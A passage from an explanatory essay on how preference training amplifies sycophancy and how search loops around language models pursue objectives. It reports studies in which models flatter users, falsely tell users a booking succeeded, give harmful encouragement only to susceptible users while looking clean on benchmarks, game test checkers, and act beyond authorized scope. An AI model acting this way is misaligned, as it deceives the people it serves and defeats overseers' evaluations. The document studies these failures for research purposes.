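where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores. If $A$ scores 0.5 more than $B$, raters choose $A$ about 62% of the time. Reinforcement learning then uses these scores as its reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the model's original behaviour.

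Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what this procedure does in the ideal case. The trained probability of an answer is proportional to its original probability times $\exp(\beta r)$:

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)} .$$

Here $x$ is the question and anything the user has said, $y$ is an answer, $r$ is its reward, and $\beta$ measures how strongly training optimizes for reward.

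Suppose a user states a false belief. Before this training, the model agrees 40% of the time and corrects the user the other 60%. Agreement scores 0.5 more than correction, and $\beta = 4$. Agreement's weight becomes $0.4 \times e^{4 \times 0.5} \approx 2.96$, while correction's weight stays at 0.6. The trained model therefore agrees with probability $2.96 / 3.56$, or about 83%.

Raters preferred agreement only 62% of the time, but training multiplied the model's odds of agreeing by more than seven. The model never had to represent what the user would believe after the conversation, or prefer one future to another. The resulting odds depend on the starting probability, the reward gap and the training pressure.

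| Agreement before training | Reward gap | β | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.5 for agreement | 1 | 52% |
| 40% | 0.5 for agreement | 4 | 83% |
| 40% | 0.5 for agreement | 8 | 97% |
| 1% | 0.5 for agreement | 4 | 7% |
| 40% | 0.5 for correction | 4 | 8% |

Training on ratings changes a model little if it almost never agrees with the user's false belief beforehand, and reduces sycophancy if raters favour correction. So the bias comes from the ratings, and training amplifies it.

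A developer could still miss the bias by looking only at average scores. Suppose every correction scores 0.5, while 95% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 5%, which are charming, score 2, so agreement averages only 0.1. With $\beta = 1$, training reduces agreement from 40% to 35%, as the averages suggest. With $\beta = 4$, agreement rises to 93% because the exponential weights the few charming answers so heavily.

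Developers can also use the reward model for search instead of training, by drawing several answers from the original model and returning the one with the highest score. If every agreeing answer outscores every correction, the best of four answers is a correction only when all four are corrections, so the system agrees with probability $1 - 0.6^4$, or 87%. The trained model in the first example agrees 83% of the time without drafting or comparing alternatives. It has amortized a search for approval, just as the chess network amortized Stockfish's search for good moves.

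The formula assumes that training can set the probability of each answer freely, which real training methods only approximate. In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration they considered. They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for agreeing answers, just large enough to stop agreement from increasing. In the worked example, a penalty of 0.5 would bring agreement back to 40%, but it would not remove any sycophancy the model had at the start.

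### How assistants respond to pressure

Sharma and colleagues provided much of the early evidence that real assistants behave this way. They tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on four tasks. The assistants gave more positive feedback on a poem, argument or mathematical solution when the user claimed to like it or to have written it, and harsher feedback when the user claimed to dislike it. When users questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2. If a user attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the error in their analysis, although they could identify the true author when asked.

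To find out whether ratings could explain this, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data using 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, then fitted a statistical model to predict which answer raters chose. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, though raters also rewarded truthfulness. No single feature changed the probability of an answer being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. But even a 56% to 44% preference corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24, which with $\beta = 4$ would raise agreement from 40% to 64%.

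On a set of 266 misconceptions, the reward model behind Claude 2 preferred a convincing sycophantic answer to a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained the user's mistake, the model usually preferred it, but for the hardest misconceptions it still chose the sycophantic answer 45% of the time. Explaining the correction therefore helps, though less when the rater cannot easily tell who is right.

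Some forms of sycophancy increased when Claude 2 was optimized against this reward model during reinforcement learning, and others did not. The model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so ratings cannot be the only cause. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) compared 13 versions of open models from five families, taken at different stages of training, and found two kinds of sycophancy with different origins. One kind, abandoning a stated answer when the user objects, was largely absent from models that had only learned to predict text but present in every model that had gone through later training. That later training includes imitation of good answers as well as rewards, so this result does not isolate the effect of ratings either.

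Yao and colleagues also found that when the objection named an alternative answer, most of these models gave up answers they were confident in as often as answers they were unsure of. An adviser weighing the user's objection against its own knowledge should give way less often when it is confident. The models' behaviour looks more like following a rule to give way to objections than judging who is right.

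### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

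The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also thinks the model's memory of earlier conversations made the problem worse in some cases. These are the company's early conclusions about its own training, and outsiders cannot check them.

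A modest reweighting could have this effect, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose the primary signal scores agreement with a false belief 0.3 below correction, while the thumbs signal scores it 0.8 above. With the primary signal alone and $\beta = 4$, training reduces agreement from 40% to 17%. If the developer instead gives the primary signal 60% of the weight and the thumbs signal 40%, the combined score favours agreement by 0.14. Training then raises agreement from 40% to 54%, even though the primary signal still has the larger weight.

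Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation in its release process and went ahead because of the users' reactions. The user test measured much the same thing as the new reward, so it was unlikely to reveal the problem with that reward. OpenAI has since said it would add sycophancy evaluations and let concerns about behaviour block a release.

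Developers now report on sycophancy as part of their safety testing. In its 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic calls sycophancy "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6. Excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising replies became slightly more common, which suggests that training against agreement can go too far. The model also said more often than earlier models that it might be in a test. This makes the improvement harder to interpret, because a model that recognises a test may answer differently outside it.

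### Effects on the people who ask

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested whether a model's agreement with users changes what they intend to do. They first compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often. They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The community had decided that all of these posters had behaved badly, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

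The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight exchanges with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as either reasonable or unreasonable. Those who talked to the agreeable version rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they were, and scored about half a point lower on willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the experiments where people imagined themselves in someone else's dispute.

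The comparison exaggerates the effect an ordinary assistant would have compared with a neutral one, because the other version was instructed to find fault. It still shows that what the system says about a dispute can change what the user plans to do about it. Neither the reply's stated source (a person or an AI) nor its style (warmer or more mechanical) made a significant difference to these judgements.

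Participants also preferred the version that agreed with them. In their preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that participants rated its answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Some called it objective or fair. If a developer trains on such ratings, answers that make people less willing to apologise will become more common. The training rewards high ratings whatever happens afterwards, so the effect on users' relationships is a by-product.

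### Treating susceptible users differently

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) show in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training on feedback can produce a more selective rule than agreeing with everyone. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already gone through safety training. Other language models played the users and gave its answers a thumbs up or down. After each round of conversations, they updated the model on this feedback and repeated the process.

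One set of conversations resembled therapy, with simulated users who wanted to do things such as take drugs or steal. When all the users rewarded encouragement, the model learned within a few rounds to encourage them. In another set, users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error they couldn't see. Users marked the model down for mentioning the error, and it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to question whether the trip was a good idea, or to carry on as if nothing had gone wrong.

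Williams and colleagues then made only a small share of the therapy users susceptible. These users' descriptions suggested that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, while the other descriptions suggested independence. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model gave them harmful encouragement and gave the rest appropriate advice. The same targeting emerged when cues other than gullibility distinguished the two groups.

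This happens because $x$ in the formula includes what the model can read about the user, so training can push the answer in different directions for different people. Suppose the model originally gives harmful encouragement 5% of the time. For the 2% of users who are susceptible, encouragement scores 1 more than good advice, and for everyone else it scores 1 less. With $\beta = 4$, training raises the rate to 74% for susceptible users and lowers it to 0.1% for the others. The average over all users falls from 5% to 1.6%.

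A developer who measured only the average would conclude that the model had become safer. Similarly, Williams and colleagues found that after training with users of whom 2% were susceptible, the model's scores on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity were indistinguishable from the original's. Adding ordinary safety data to the training improved the benchmark scores but reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly.

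Williams and colleagues call some of these simulated users' reactions unrealistic, and the experiment can't show how many real users would reward harmful encouragement. But the effect doesn't require many such users, and the same pattern appeared when the researchers trained other models, including one with 27 billion weights.

The rule "if the user seems dependent, encourage; otherwise, caution" is a heuristic, because the model compares no outcomes when it applies the rule. It is also a conditional strategy, in the sense that it treats people differently according to what will earn a good rating from each. It can be both because the comparison of outcomes happened during training. Similarly, a person who reads a fraudster's script aloud is following simple rules, but the script can still be a strategy.

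### Is this the pursuit of a goal?

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the updated GPT-4o "so clearly has different goals" from those the company wanted. One argument for this description is that answers consistently lean towards what the user will like, across poems, factual questions and quarrels, so assuming that the assistant seeks approval predicts them well. That is enough for goal-directedness in the predictive sense. The influence also adapts to the user, which a fixed habit of flattery would not do. The assistants that Sharma and colleagues tested were more critical of a poem when the user disliked it, so they were matching the user's opinion rather than simply praising.

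The opposing argument is that the goal of winning approval predicts the behaviour well only up to a point. The GPT-4o update flattered users so heavily that it caused a public backlash, and OpenAI withdrew it. A system pursuing approval over weeks would have done better with subtler flattery. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI admitting that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The reward came from immediate reactions, which explains the excess. The chess network showed the same kind of failure when it wandered in won positions, where the training scores no longer distinguished better moves from worse ones.

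There is also some evidence that several mechanisms produce sycophancy. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) studied three proposed modes of sycophancy in 948 situations involving social pressure. The outputs were so similar that a classifier reading the text alone identified the mode only 57.8% of the time. Inside the network, however, the modes had distinct representations, relied on different attention circuits (the parts that move information between words) and emerged at different stages of processing. This fits a collection of rules better than a single drive for approval, although one goal could also use several mechanisms.

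A more decisive test is whether the system finds new means when the usual ones fail. In part of the booking experiment, it seems to pass. Williams and colleagues removed conversations from the training data that another model, GPT-4o-mini, judged harmful. This stopped the trained model from learning to lie about bookings, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

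However, training found that detour by changing the model's weights. The model, its users and the repeated updates together form an optimizing system in Flint's sense, because blocking one route to good ratings led the process to another. This doesn't show whether the finished model would do the same with its weights fixed. Discouraging the booking was also already one of the model's tactics without the filter, so the filter may have strengthened an existing response instead of prompting a new one.

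An experimenter could test the finished model by blocking its usual tactic during a conversation. For example, the experimenter could tell the booking model that the user can see the tool's error message, so that lying would earn a thumbs down. A model that had only learned to report success after any error would still lie. A model that pursued approval would try something else, such as blaming the airline, even if training had never rewarded that. The test resembles the one that separates goals from habits in rats, but it is informative only if the model had not already learned the alternative in training. Most of the conversations in Williams and colleagues' experiments lasted one or two exchanges, which is too short to show much persistence of this kind.

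Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning before it answered. The reasoning often showed a willingness to manipulate susceptible users, nearly always on the grounds that this was for their own good. Although this suggests a strategy, a model's written reasoning need not reflect the process that produces its answer. The team suspected that training had taught the model to justify behaviour it already favoured, and they drew no firm conclusion about intent.

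Sycophancy currently seems best described as a learned policy for winning immediate approval that varies with who is asking. There is little evidence that models invent new ways to win approval after training. This is a weaker form of goal pursuit than planning, but it still undermines the hope that a question-answering system that relies on heuristics will not change its users.

### Persuasion as an assigned task

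Sycophancy differs from persuasion that somebody requests. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares human persuaders with AI models instructed to move people towards a given position, using four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. On British policy questions, elite debaters shifted agreement by 8.3 percentage points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters. Among people who had opposed the position beforehand, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human persuader, depending on the group of persuaders.

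In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations by 21.3 pence per person compared with the neutral chat, and professional canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence.

The instructions in these experiments supplied the aim, so the result shows what the models can do when given a goal, rather than what they pursue by default. Persuasion also pushes everyone towards the same position, unlike sycophancy, which pushes people further towards the views they already hold. Suppose two users rate a policy at 30 and 70 out of 100. Persuasion in its favour might move them to 40 and 75, while sycophancy might move them to 25 and 75. The average would rise by 7.5 points with persuasion but stay the same with sycophancy, so an experiment that measured only average opinion would miss the sycophancy.

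The AI's advantage did not seem to require elaborate planning either. The models wrote an average of 294 words per reply in under a second, while elite debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the models down and limited them to messages of human length, the models lost their advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted its effect, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. A simple rule, "give many relevant facts quickly", could produce much of this effect. If developers rewarded a system for changing users' minds, it would therefore not need to learn a sophisticated strategy.

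In September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. But these were mostly isolated conversations in paid studies, whereas people return to an assistant that agrees with them. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the influence.

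## How running a language model in a loop restores search

A model that has learned to win approval may have nothing new to try when its usual tactic fails. A short program can make up for this by calling the model again and checking each new output until one passes. The model's weights stay frozen, so it learns nothing from the failures. But the model, checker and program together carry out a search, so the loop can make a system that answers by rules of thumb pursue a target.

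### From one answer to many

Suppose a user wants a function that sorts dates written in several formats. A loop might handle the request like this:

1. The program sends the request to the model, which writes a candidate function. The model picks each word or word fragment at random according to its predicted probabilities, so another call usually produces a different function.
2. A checker runs the candidate on test lists and reports whether it passes.
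3. The program keeps a candidate that passes. It discards one that fails, or returns it to the model with the error message so that the model can extend or correct it.
4. The program stops when it has a passing candidate or has used up its budget of calls.

If each try is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, then all $N$ tries fail with probability $(1-p)^N$. The chance of at least one right answer is therefore

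$$1 - (1-p)^N .$$

With $p = 5\%$, the chance of getting at least one right answer in 50 independent tries is $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or about 92%.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave language models up to 10,000 tries per problem and measured "coverage", the share of problems with at least one right answer. On competitive programming problems, the coverage of Gemma-2B, a small Google model, rose from 0.02% with one try to 7.1% with 10,000.

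The formula overestimates the benefit of repeated tries when it uses one average $p$ for questions of different difficulty. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the example of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is right on 27% of its tries at 128 problems from the MATH benchmark. If the problems were equally hard, ten tries would produce at least one correct answer for 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems. Likewise, a model with an average of 5% could have a 10% chance on half of the questions and no chance on the rest. Fifty tries would then solve just under 50% of the questions, not 92%, because more tries don't help with questions the model can't answer.

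### When the checker makes mistakes

A right answer among 50 is useful only if the program can identify it. Suppose the checker accepts every right answer and 2% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 tries with $p = 5\%$, 50 are right and 950 are wrong. The checker accepts all 50 right answers and 19 wrong ones, so 50 of the 69 accepted answers, or 72%, are right.

Iyengar derives a general formula for a program that picks at random among the accepted answers. Let $\tau$ be the share of right answers that the checker passes and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it passes. Then

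$$a = \tau p, \qquad s = a + f(1-p), \qquad S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left(1 - (1-s)^N\right).$$

Here, $a$ is the chance that a try is right and passes, $s$ is the chance that it passes, right or wrong, and $S_N$ is the chance that the program returns a right answer after $N$ tries. More tries bring $S_N$ closer to $a/s$ but never above it. In the example, $S_N$ is 70% after 50 tries and would be 72% after a million.

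The limit depends on the question's difficulty as well as on the checker. The table shows results for the same 2% checker on easier and harder questions.

| Chance that one try is right | At least one right answer in 50 tries | System returns a right answer after 50 tries | Limit with unlimited tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Over 99.9% | 93% | 93% |
| 5% | 92% | 70% | 72% |
| 1% | 39% | 26% | 34% |
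| 0.1% | 5% | 3% | 5% |

In the last row, about 95% of the answers that pass are wrong, so a loop is least trustworthy on the hard questions where people have the most reason to search.

Real checkers let wrong answers through. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, used the unit tests from two programming benchmarks as checkers, then ran the accepted programs on much more thorough tests. Accepted programs from weaker models failed the thorough tests more often. Some models could not have matched a single try by GPT-4o even with unlimited tries.

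Stroebl and colleagues also applied a penalty for each wrong program that was accepted, and the best number of tries was then often below ten. Problems that remain unsolved after several tries tend to be hard, so a program that passes on one of them is more likely to be wrong. If each try has a 1% chance of being right, for example, only 34% of accepted answers are right. At that rate, returning nothing is better if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good.

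A better model does not stop wrong programs from passing the tests. Iyengar found that 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a small model, passed the original tests of the HumanEval programming benchmark, compared with 31% of GPT-4o's. The stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but a fixed set of tests is less likely to catch them. Its accepted programs can still be more reliable. If a model is right 80% of the time and 31% of its wrong answers pass, 93% of its accepted answers are right.

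Many questions have no automatic test for whether an answer is correct. A program can then return the most common answer or use another model as a judge. On MATH, Brown and colleagues found that going from 100 to 10,000 tries raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the success rate of picking an answer by voting or with a learned scoring model rose at best from 40.5% to 41.4%.

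Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar examined eight language models' verdicts on answers to 500 maths problems, and at least six of the eight accepted a third of the wrong answers. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single one made almost no difference on these problems, but it raised the success rate by up to 4.8 percentage points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

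### Searching over partial answers

A loop can also check an answer while the model is still building it. Tree of Thoughts, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this by branching over intermediate reasoning steps, or "thoughts". *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (Sharon, 2026) restates the method in the vocabulary of older planning programs, where a "heuristic" is an estimate of how promising a partial solution is, rather than a rule that gives a response directly.

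Sharon divides the method into a mechanism that proposes next steps, one that evaluates partial solutions, a test for whether the goal has been reached, and a strategy for choosing which branch to extend. In the Game of 24, for example, a player uses arithmetic to combine four numbers into 24. Given 4, 7, 8 and 8, the model might propose 8 + 8 = 16, which leaves 4, 7 and 16, but these can't make 24. It might also propose 8 ÷ 8 = 1, which leaves 1, 4 and 7. From there, 7 − 1 = 6 and 4 × 6 = 24.

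A model that writes a single line of reasoning and starts with 8 + 8 cannot reach 24 unless it goes back. The program instead collects several first steps, has the model rate each one as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", and asks it to continue from the best few. The program uses ordinary arithmetic to check whether the final result is 24. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the program keeps track of the branches and sends the model the whole line of reasoning each time.

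Checking partial answers can greatly reduce the number of tries needed. Suppose an answer takes ten steps, and the model gets each step right one time in five if the earlier ones are right. A complete answer is then right about once in ten million tries. If the program draws five proposals for each step and a reliable evaluator identifies any right one, each step succeeds with probability $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67%, and all ten succeed about 2% of the time. If the model used the same amount of writing to produce five complete answers, the chance that any of them was right would be about one in two million.

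The loop restores search, but learned judgements still guide it. Many of these programs keep only the best few partial answers of each length and can't return to one they have dropped, so a single bad rating can eliminate the only branch that works. Sharon found that all the surveyed systems that rated partial answers by how promising they seemed relied on a learned model for the rating, rather than calculating it from an explicit model of the problem. They therefore lack the guarantees of classical methods such as shortest-path search, which always finds the best route on its map.

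### Loops that use tools

A loop can also carry out actions. The model writes a command, the program running the loop executes it and adds the result to the text, and the model reads that text before writing its next command. A coding system might open a file, edit it, run the tests, read an error message and edit again.

In 2024, Brown and colleagues used such a loop on SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real problem reports from software projects. The model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, had tools for reading and editing code, and each attempt was a sequence of commands. One attempt solved 15.9% of the problems. With 250 attempts per problem, at least one succeeded on 56%, while the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. The 56% assumes that the benchmark's own tests are available to pick out the successful attempt.

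This system searches in two places. The outer program selects among finished attempts, and within each attempt the model responds to failures by trying something else, without needing code that defines a score. The model's target within an attempt comes from the user's instructions, the tool results, and whatever it has learned to treat as success.

Failed candidates can also do more harm when the system takes actions. In the Game of 24, a discarded step wastes only some computing time. A command that deletes a file or sends a message has already had its effect when the program discards the attempt, unless the whole attempt runs in an isolated copy. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that agents in long loops had sometimes gone beyond their authorized scope.

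### A search system for visual puzzles

ARC-AGI-2 is a benchmark of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has two guesses to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that combines repeated sampling, tool use and judging without training a model.

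The system generates up to 29 candidate solutions with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Eight come from reasoning about the grids as text, ten from looking at an image of them, and eleven from writing a program that transforms them. In most of the program-writing attempts, the model runs its program and revises it after seeing the results. If the early candidates match, the system skips the rest. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then each read all the candidates with their reasoning and rank the two they judge most likely to be correct. Each first choice earns two points and each second choice earns one. The system submits the two grids with the most points as its guesses.

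The system solved 72.9% of the benchmark's unpublished puzzles at a cost of $38.99 per puzzle. When the organisers announced the result in February 2026, the next-best entry had solved 54.2%. GPT-5.2 alone, at its highest reasoning setting, solved 52.9% at $1.90 per puzzle, so the search gained 20 points at about 20 times the cost. Land notes that newer models had already narrowed the gap at much lower cost, so the figures measure what a loop added to models of late 2025.

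In a run on the public puzzles, the system solved 128 of 167 test grids. For 22 of the unsolved grids, no candidate was right. For the other 17, at least one candidate was right but the judges did not choose it. For one of the solved grids, all the candidates were wrong, but a judge combined parts of several into a correct answer.

The candidates often made the same mistake. For one grid, twelve candidates gave the same wrong answer, eight gave another wrong answer, and only one was right. The judges included the right answer in their two guesses, but a majority vote would have missed it. Across the run, the judges solved seven more grids than majority voting would have. But in one puzzle, they sided with a wrong majority. The examples showed water flowing downwards, and the test grid added walls that blocked it. Most candidates ignored the walls, and the judges dismissed the few that handled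 them.

### The objective is in the checker

For repeated sampling, the whole system fits in one line. Write $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$, and $C$ for the checker's score. The system returns

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in \{y_1, \dots, y_N\}} C(y), \qquad y_i \sim p_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The model supplies the candidates, and $C$ determines which one is best. The loop searches for a high score on an explicit objective, which is what Hubinger and colleagues require of an optimizer, even if the model itself does no such search. Changing $C$ changes the objective without changing the model's weights.

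Suppose that the town council that wants to save water asks a model for a report on water meters, and that 5% of the model's reports are misleading because they hide the costs. Instead of sending the council a single report, a program draws 50 and sends the one that a checker rates most likely to persuade the council to adopt meters. If the misleading reports get the highest ratings, the council receives one whenever there is any among the 50, which happens 92% of the time. If the checker instead rejects every report that leaves out the costs, the council almost never receives a misleading one.

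Testing the model alone would correctly show that it misleads 5% of the time, but that rate would be badly wrong for either system. Finding no goal in the model's weights would be just as incomplete, because the first loop steers the council's decision even though the model may have no preference about it.

Restoring search does not by itself make a system world-directed. When a candidate fails, a loop with a proof checker keeps searching for a correct answer, as a theorem prover does. A loop whose checker predicts readers' decisions also keeps searching, but it does world-directed optimization.

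The loop can also supply the flexibility that a learned habit lacks. If the booking model falsely reports success and a checker that predicts users' ratings rejects the report, the program samples the model again and may get one of its rarer responses, such as blaming the airline. The system as a whole then tries other means when its usual ones fail.

In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Millidge argues that the objective is the only thing that matters, and the only thing developers can control, in an unlimited direct optimizer, whereas the training data also matters in an amortized one. A loop around a language model combines both kinds of optimizer, so choosing the data carefully can't make up for a bad checker.

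### How far a visible, bounded goal reassures

A goal in a wrapper is easier to inspect and control than one in a network's weights. Developers can read the checker's code, limit the number of calls and switch the loop off. A loop that starts fresh for each question, as Land's does, carries nothing over to the next one. Sharon also stresses that in tree search the program, not the model, controls which branches to explore. If the checker tests a proof or an arithmetic result, anyone can see what the system is looking for and when it will stop.

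This openness is much weaker when the checker is another model. Land's judges are asked in writing to find the right rule, but the standard they apply is in GPT-5.2's weights. Such standards can also fail in unfamiliar fields. Iyengar reports that choosing the answer scored highest by one combination of judges and scoring models gave 86–93% correct answers on maths problems but about 43% on GPQA, which was worse than using a single judge. Openness is also lost if the search moves inside the network, as when developers train models to try alternatives within their own reasoning.

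Even a fully readable checker measures only a stand-in for what people want. A program can pass the tests without working, and a search will find such programs even if no part of the system intends to cheat. Stroebl and colleagues found that the wrong programs that passed the tests also followed the requested style less closely, which the tests did not measure.

The number of tries then affects how safe the system is. Suppose one output in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the checker and scores higher than any honest answer. With ten tries, the system returns such an output about 1% of the time. With 1,000 tries, this rises to about 63%, and with 10,000 it is almost certain. A limit on the number of tries is therefore reassuring only if it is much smaller than the average number of tries the model needs to produce such an output.

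The checker can select only from the candidates the model proposes, so what the system does depends on the model's habits as well as the checker's goal. In Land's run, seven of the ten image-based candidates solved one puzzle that none of the eleven code-writing candidates solved, while only code-writing candidates solved another. Detailed instructions on how to reason made the candidates more alike and the results on hard puzzles worse.

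This limit gives some protection when a program chooses among complete answers. If the model makes $N$ tries, the chance that the program returns a particular answer is at most $N$ times the chance that the model gives it in one try. With 50 tries, the program returns a one-in-a-million answer at most 50 times in a million. The system stays close to the model's ordinary behaviour, much as Millidge expects of amortized systems.

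Checking partial answers removes most of this protection. In the ten-step example, 50 short calls raised the chance of one particular answer from one in ten million to about one in 50. The loop can reach an unusual sequence through steps that are each fairly ordinary for the model. Tool use weakens the limit further, because each result adds text to the model's input and changes which outputs are likely. So the argument that a heuristic answerer stays near its training data applies fairly well to a loop that picks the best of a few answers, but poorly to one that runs for many steps and checks its progress.

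Developers therefore need to test the loop they intend to use. Iyengar's method runs the model and checker on a small set of questions with known answers, estimates the error rates of both, and predicts which combination of models, tries and checks will work best. On new questions, the predicted combination came within 0.8 percentage points of the best available. But the estimates hold only for that model and checker together, so developers have to measure the checker again whenever they change the model.

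## Whether open scientific and mathematical questions require hypothesis search

A loop can add search to a model that answers from learned rules, and some people argue that the most valuable questions require search. They reason that if nobody has solved a problem, the training data contain no solution for a network to store, so a system that solves it must generate hypotheses and test them. On this view, a question-answering system made only of heuristics would fail on the questions people most want it to answer.

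Millidge's textbook from 2100 is the purest case, because an accurate predictor of existing text can only give today's guesses about its contents. In a footnote to *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, he allows one odd exception, a stage at which a model can work out the real solution but cannot yet predict that its source texts would lack it.

### New answers from old knowledge

The argument works for the textbook but not for every question without a recorded answer. Most pairs of 30-digit numbers have never been added, yet anyone who has learned to carry digits can add them. The claim therefore has to be limited to questions that no known method can answer.

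Some of those questions still have answers that follow from published facts. In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, while others reported unusually viscous blood in people with Raynaud's syndrome, which cuts off circulation to the fingers and toes. Hardly anyone had connected the two findings. Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial later found that it helped some patients.

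A network could make such a connection with a fairly local rule, such as "if a substance lowers something that is too high in a disease, suggest it". So it can produce an answer it hasn't stored. But 10,000 findings make about 50 million pairs, most of them worthless, and something has to pick out the good ones. A network might do that with a learned sense of which pairs look promising, much as the chess network judges moves, or by scoring many pairs one by one. Someone still had to run the trial, because the existing papers didn't settle whether fish oil worked.

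### Discovery as search

The idea that discovery is a search is much older than language models. In *Human Problem Solving* (1972), Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described a problem as a space of possible states, with moves from one state to another and a test for whether the goal has been reached. Most such spaces are too large to explore fully, so people use rules of thumb to decide where to look. Pat Langley, Simon and two colleagues applied this idea to science in *Scientific Discovery* (1987), using programs that rediscovered known laws from data.

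One of these programs, BACON, searched for a combination of measurements that stays constant. When two quantities rose together, it tried their ratio. When one rose while the other fell, it tried their product. The table shows these rules applied to modern figures for five planets, with distance from the sun $D$ and orbital period $P$ measured relative to the Earth's.

| Planet | $D$ | $P$ | $D/P$ | $D^2/P$ | $D^3/P^2$ |
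|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.18 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

Distance $D$ and period $P$ rise together, so the program tries $D/P$. This ratio falls as $D$ rises, so the program multiplies the two and gets $D^2/P$. $D^2/P$ rises as $D/P$ falls, so it multiplies those and gets $D^3/P^2$, which is constant. This is Kepler's third law. Each rule is a heuristic, since it responds directly to a feature of the data, but the program as a whole searches, because it generates formulas and keeps the one that passes a test.

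David Klahr and Kevin Dunbar (1988) argued that discovery involves searching a space of experiments as well as a space of hypotheses. They taught adults to program a toy vehicle called BigTrak, then asked them to find out what an unexplained key, RPT, did. Most people first guessed that the number after RPT set how many times to repeat something. It actually set how many of the last instructions to repeat.

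The program "forward, RPT 1" can't distinguish the hypothesis "RPT 1 repeats the whole program once" from "RPT 1 repeats the last instruction", because both predict the same movement. "Forward, left, RPT 1" can, because the predictions differ. Klahr and Dunbar found that some people reached the right hypothesis mainly by searching their memory for what they knew about such devices, while others reached it only by running experiments without a definite hypothesis in mind. Recall can therefore contribute to discovery, even in people.

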